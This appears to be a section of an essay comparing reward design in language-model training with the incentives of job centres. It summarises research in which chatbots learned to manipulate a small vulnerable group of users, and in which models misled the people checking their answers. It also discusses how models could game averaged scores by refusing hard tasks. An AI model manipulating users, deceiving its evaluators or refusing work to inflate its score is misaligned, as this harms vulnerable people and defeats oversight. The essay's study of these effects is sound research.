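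A model's borderline tasks also change as it learns. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) points out that a problem's usefulness in training depends on whether the current model can solve it. A task with p = 0.01 may reach 0.5 later as the model learns skills from other tasks, and by then the easy tasks have almost stopped influencing training. The weakest pupils in a school, by contrast, may not get another chance before the exam. The neglected tasks are also not people, so a group of users suffers only if the model nearly always fails at what they ask for, or if the developer stops training before it reaches their tasks.

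### When a model recognises vulnerable users

A model that can tell users apart can do harm if its reward measures the wrong thing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, 2 percent of the users rated answers highly when they encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to give such answers to those users and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

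The chatbot recognised the users it mistreated from background information in the conversation. Some descriptions suggested that a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also occurred without such obvious clues. The chatbot showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A test of typical users would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because a chatbot that mistreats only 2 percent of users still behaves well with the other 98 percent.

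This differs from the neglect found in job centres because the vulnerable users gave high ratings. Their ratings would have looked good even if reported separately, and a rule that raised the lowest group's rating would not have protected them. The developer would need to measure whether users were better off and report the results separately for vulnerable users.

The experiment had no real users. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people checking their answers. That study involved real people but did not test whether a model picks out a vulnerable minority.

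Models usually have no information about the paid raters who judge their answers, so they can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A developer could likewise give a model less information about its users, to keep it from learning tricks that work only on certain groups. But that would also make it harder to give each group the style it prefers.

### Refusing requests and saving effort

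Whether training rewards a model for refusing requests depends on how the developer counts refusals. If a refused maths problem scores zero, like a wrong answer, the model gains nothing by refusing. If the developer leaves refusals out of the average, the model can raise its score by refusing hard problems, just as a job centre can by turning away clients who are hard to place.

User ratings can have a similar gap, because people who give up on a chatbot may not stop to rate it. If all 100 users rate a chatbot and 80 are satisfied, the average is 80 percent. If ten of the dissatisfied users quit without rating it, the average rises to 89 percent, although no more users are satisfied. Training on those ratings could therefore reward a model for driving away the people it serves badly. To find out whether this happens, a developer would need to track the users who quit.

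Models can also vary how much work they do for each request, since many reason at length in writing before they answer. A contractor parks clients partly because it keeps the money it does not spend on them. A model keeps no money and gives up no free time when it works, so it has no private reason to do less. But the developer pays for the computing and may include that cost in the reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each extra page of reasoning loses 0.03 points. If another page raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points on one kind of task and 2 points on another, training will favour writing the page only for the first. With the same numbers, the contractor in the earlier example gave its type B clients no help. This time, the principal set the penalty and can change it. For example, *Think in Blocks* (2025) describes a reward that penalises long reasoning more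 heavily as accuracy rises, so the model shortens its reasoning mainly on tasks it already does well.

### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Caseworkers may disregard a job centre's score, as those in Corpus Christi seem to have done. Training changes a model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model aims for a high reward. Its earlier training can act like a caseworker's values, but the effect may not last. Williams and colleagues used chatbots that had already had safety training, yet the chatbots learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of further training.

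The developer also chooses the training tasks, so the model, like a job centre with a fixed caseload, can raise its average only by doing better on the tasks it has. This prevents cream skimming (picking easier tasks) unless refusals or missing ratings allow it.

Scarcity is also different here, because a model can often improve at one task without getting worse at others. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that if a model can solve every task, the plain mean and GRPO's version of it lead to the same best result, a model that always answers correctly. The weights on different tasks then affect only how training reaches that result. Real models may never reach it, however, and a model that must use the same style for everyone cannot please people who want different styles.

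Davis and Recht also point out that training on correct answers achieves nothing if neither the model nor the developer can produce any. Giving more weight to a neglected group's tasks won't help in that case. The developer has to supply examples, break the tasks into easier steps or start with a better model.

A developer can also test the effect of its choice of measure by training two copies of a model, one on the average reward and one on the reward for the worst-served group, and comparing them. A ministry has no equivalent test, because it cannot run the same job centre twice with the same clients. Training two copies of the largest models would be very expensive, so developers may have to rely on smaller ones.
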